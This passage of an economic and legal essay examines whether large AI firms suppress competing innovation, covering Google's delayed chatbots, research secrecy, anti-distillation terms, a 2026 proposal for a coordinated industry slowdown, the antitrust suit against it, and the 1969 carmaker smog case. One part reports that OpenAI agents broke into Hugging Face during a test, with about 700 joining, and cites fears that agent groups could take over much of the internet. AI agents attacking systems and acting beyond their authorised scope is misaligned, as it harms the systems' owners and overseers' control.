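This dependence gives the large firms two opposing incentives. Suppose a developer's growth earns a cloud company 30 from supplying it with computing, but loses the company 20 in sales of its own AI products. The company gains 10 and has no reason to hold the developer back. If it lost 40 in sales instead, it would gain by supplying less computing or charging more for it. A developer with several suppliers can resist this by moving its work, though not quickly, since it may have signed contracts for years ahead.

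Revenue figures therefore refute the idea that technology giants can reliably keep a newcomer from growing, but large firms may still be able to profit from a newcomer's growth and influence what it does. To test this second possibility, investigators would need to know whether an investor had ever rationed computing power or pressed a developer to drop a competing product. The start-ups in licence-and-hire deals fit Lemley and Wansley's account better. Inflection, Adept and Groq gave up much of their independence while they were still small enough for a large company to take their key people in a single deal.

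## Do AI companies hold back research that threatens their business?

Outsiders may not find out that an AI company is holding back its own research unless an employee talks or a rival releases something similar. They can at least see the deal when a company buys a rival or hires away its staff.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

In January 2020, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena that they thought conversed more sensibly than any other. Google didn't release even a public demo, citing safety and bias. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but outsiders couldn't try it until August 2022, and then only in restricted versions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 that year.

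Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted Google to release the chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) that executives refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded the start-up Character.AI. In 2024, Google licensed its technology and hired them back.

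The commercial explanation is that Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, much of it shown beside search results, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. The New York Times raised this conflict in *A New Chat Bot Is a "Code Red" for Google's Search Business* (2022). Suppose a chatbot would earn Google $10 million but cost it $15 million in search advertising, so that launching it would lose Google $5 million. If a rival's chatbot were already taking that $15 million, Google would gain $10 million by launching its own.

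The innocent explanation for Google's delay in releasing a chatbot is that chatbots made things up, and people trusted Google to be right. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. He had some reason to worry, because Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, that November after three days of public ridicule. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

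Google was also cautious about products that hardly threatened search. In May 2022 it announced an image generator, Imagen, but withheld it, citing the risk of misuse and social bias. Few advertisers would have left Google because people could generate pictures, so fear for search revenue can't fully explain its caution. But Google had been quick to use language models where they helped its main business. It added one, BERT, to its search engine in 2019, about a year after publishing it. This fits Lemley and Wansley's idea that large firms steer research toward existing products.

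Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT appeared and opened it to users in the United States and Britain the following month. It can't have solved the problem of false answers in that time, so its safety standards evidently depended on what competitors were doing. The standards may still have been sincere, because ChatGPT had given Google more to lose by waiting. It had also accustomed the public to chatbots that make mistakes, so a flawed launch would do less damage.

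Both motives probably mattered, and no public document shows which mattered more. If Google feared for its search business, it overestimated the danger, at least at first, much as AT&T's managers did with magnetic recording. Its search revenue grew from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. Google's researchers had also published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so the company didn't keep the underlying invention secret.

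### Keeping a method secret

Google has since become less willing to publish. Citing current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025) that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. OpenAI had already stopped describing its main models in detail. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

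Keeping a useful method secret is different from abandoning it. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to halve the cost of running a chatbot. If it uses the method without publishing it, its customers may get lower prices or a better model, but other researchers have to discover the method themselves. If it neither uses nor publishes the method, nobody benefits. Only the second case resembles a sleeping patent, and even then the laboratory, unlike a patent owner, can't stop others from using the method if they discover it independently.

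Secrecy can still slow a field down. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, other companies would have had to invent something similar before they could build on it, whereas a patent obliges its owner to publish the invention. Delaying competitors in this way is a strong commercial motive for secrecy, especially for a company that has watched a competitor build a popular product on its published work. Companies can also defend secrecy on safety grounds, since a paper on how to make models better at hacking could help criminals, but that argument hardly applies to a method that only makes chatbots cheaper.

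The Financial Times also quoted an employee who said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model performed worse than rivals. The same employee said the company had blocked another paper exposing weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publication might look like retaliation. If DeepMind did block the Gemini paper, it concealed a result about a product already in use rather than suppressing an innovation.

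### Which approaches get the money

Companies now decide most of what gets built in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. This is in large part because few universities can afford the chips needed for training. The figure covers finished models, so it is weak evidence of who came up with the ideas behind them.

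In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos sorted AI papers by topic and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities did. Companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, which they have and universities mostly lack.

This could happen without suppression, because most researchers will choose a method that works much better than the rest, whoever employs them. The risk is that they all stop looking for alternatives at once, as firms can in Callander and colleagues' model.

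Some well-known researchers have left large companies to pursue other research. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta since 2013, argued for years that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and favoured systems that learn how the physical world behaves. At the end of 2025 he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

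Their departures suggest that large companies had become worse places to pursue these ideas, but not that the companies blocked them. Meta paid for LeCun's research for years and let him publish it, and he said it would partner with his new company. Meta's shift toward language models looks more like a bet that they would sell than an attempt to protect its advertising business, which LeCun's ideas did not obviously threaten.

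LeCun raised $1 billion, which shows that investors will fund an alternative if someone famous proposes it. A 28-year-old engineer with the same idea might not get a meeting. Departures by famous researchers are therefore poor evidence of how many ideas go unfunded, because the people who gave up and joined the main project don't appear in the news. Better evidence would be how often large laboratories turn down unusual proposals from junior staff, and whether those ideas later succeed elsewhere.

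### Contracts that forbid customers to compete

AI companies also try to limit what their customers develop. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms forbid using its services to build competing products, including by training other AI models. Google has similar terms.

The companies mainly want to prevent unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer sends millions of questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper one to give similar answers. Suppose the original cost 100 to develop and a copy costs 5. The copier can charge much less, and if this happens every time, nobody will want to pay the 100. This is the usual argument for patents and copyright, and it's a good one. The companies add that a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

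In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both companies were making allegations about competitors, although using fraudulent accounts would be hard to defend whatever one thinks of distillation.

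AI developers are in an awkward position here because they trained their own models on other people's text without permission. They may also have weaker legal protection than Thomson Reuters had against ROSS. Thomson Reuters owned the copyright in its headnotes, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies usually own no copyright in what their models produce. The companies must then rely on contracts, which don't bind someone who gets the output from a third party.

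A ban on copying a model is easier to justify than a ban on using it to build anything that competes. An engineer who asks Claude to fix an error in her own chatbot's code isn't copying Claude. As AI writes a larger share of software, a broad ban becomes more like a toolmaker forbidding customers to make tools. Such bans can hold back new competitors without any sale, lawsuit or patent, though it's unclear how often companies enforce them against ordinary customers.

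Anthropic has restricted a customer for competitive reasons at least once. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The timing resembles Facebook's treatment of MessageMe. Unlike MessageMe, which had no substitute for Facebook, Windsurf could turn to other AI suppliers. Having several suppliers helps less with bans on building competing models, because all the leading companies have such bans.

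### The proposal to slow down together

In all these cases a company acted alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that competitors slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

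Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could move faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

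Amodei thought a delay would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to stop training models, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

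The incident is good evidence for the safety case because an outside organisation investigated it and it embarrassed the company involved. The evidence that AI was speeding up its own development was more mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026), though its chief later said AI had helped with some of the laboratory's recent gains.

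An AI company that slowed down alone could lose customers to rivals and leave the public no safer, since the rivals would carry on. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a July 2026 statement.

Companies that wanted only profit would make the same request. Suppose two laboratories each earn 100 and can spend 40 to rush out a stronger model. If only one rushes, it takes 50 of the other's earnings.

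| | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|
| Both rush | 60 and 60 |
| One rushes | 110 for that firm, 50 for the other |
| Neither rushes | 100 and 100 |

Each firm earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither rushes than if both do. An agreement to wait is therefore worth 40 to each firm even if the new model is safe, in which case customers miss out on a better product. If the model is dangerous, the agreement may protect everyone. We can therefore infer little about a firm's motive from its request for an agreement.

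The sacrifices a company makes without an agreement among competitors are better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Inviting evaluators in is a real sacrifice, and it could expose embarrassing facts. But it is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind, and Amodei made the industry-wide slowdown conditional on coordination.

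The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace. He pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps companies in their current order. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise reassures companies that might otherwise refuse to take part, but it would also worry a competition authority.

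In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit AI's role in improving itself and the overall pace of frontier development. Such a law would take the final decision away from the companies. It could still help them, since large firms can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's earlier call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict Anthropic long before it restricted a small start-up, but it would also slow a start-up that was about to catch up.

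### The lawsuit and the antitrust exemption

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination took place on September 12, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei published his essay that day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to the companies' chatbots.

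The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to a private agreement between competitors. This distinction is sensible, but it makes their case harder to prove. Public support for an essay isn't obviously a commitment to do anything, and Amodei's essay said that some coordination would need government support. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got or will get a worse product than they otherwise would have.

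Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. The request seems to have grown, or at least others took it to be broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

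Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the exemption request "a ruse". Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

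Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because incumbents would benefit from an exemption that lets them cooperate and regulation that keeps entrants out. But a company can have a selfish reason to make a true claim, and Ferguson was describing an incentive, not assessing whether the danger is real.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it did not name the experts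 it quoted.

One expert raised a deeper problem, which is that American courts may weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition but are reluctant to count other benefits, such as safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to share methods for testing AI could probably survive this rule, since testing can improve the products that companies compete to sell. An agreement to delay the release of models looks much more like the engineers' ban, even if the delay would prevent a disaster. If courts treated it the same way, a real slowdown would require legislation.

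### The carmakers and the smog

The US government has before accused competitors of jointly delaying a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay devices that reduce pollution from cars, according to the history website Pop History Dig. Los Angeles had heavy smog at the time, much of it from car exhaust.

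The carmakers had agreed in 1953 to research pollution jointly, and in 1955 to share their patents. They said the cooperation was meant to advance the technology, but the government said it removed any reason to hurry, since no carmaker could gain an advantage by being first. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the government also accused the carmakers of using the patent agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors. The government said the carmakers finally acted only because outside companies had developed similar devices. Chrysler replied that such charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

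The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emissions standards, according to ELR's summary of a later ruling, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

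No court in that case decided whether the agreement had delayed anything. The parties consented to the original terms before any testimony or finding of fact, according to the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which later changed those terms. In related private lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The case therefore doesn't prove that the companies agreed to do nothing, but it shows how a safety partnership could hide such an agreement.

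Critics of the AI companies can fairly point out that the carmakers also described their agreement as cooperation against a public danger. But the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device. The device added to the cost of a car while most of the benefit went to other people, so each carmaker had a reason not to install it. The AI companies propose to delay the product they sell to allow more time for safety work. An equivalent agreement among carmakers would have been to postpone faster cars until better brakes were available.

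The carmakers also worked through private committees, while Amodei published his plan and asked for outside evaluators and a law. Publicity makes a hidden conspiracy less likely, but a slowdown could still do harm because competitors can restrict output in public too. The evaluators matter more, because if they could check that the companies spent the extra time on safety, the public would have a safeguard that people in Los Angeles lacked in the 1950s.

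Outside competition also works differently in the two cases. Independent inventors could threaten the carmakers' alleged agreement by proving that a pollution device worked, since regulators could then require it. An AI slowdown agreement could instead be threatened by a developer outside it that released a stronger model and took the members' customers. That risk would limit both the profit and the safety that members could gain from a purely private agreement. Companies that want safety and companies that want protection from competitors therefore both have a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.
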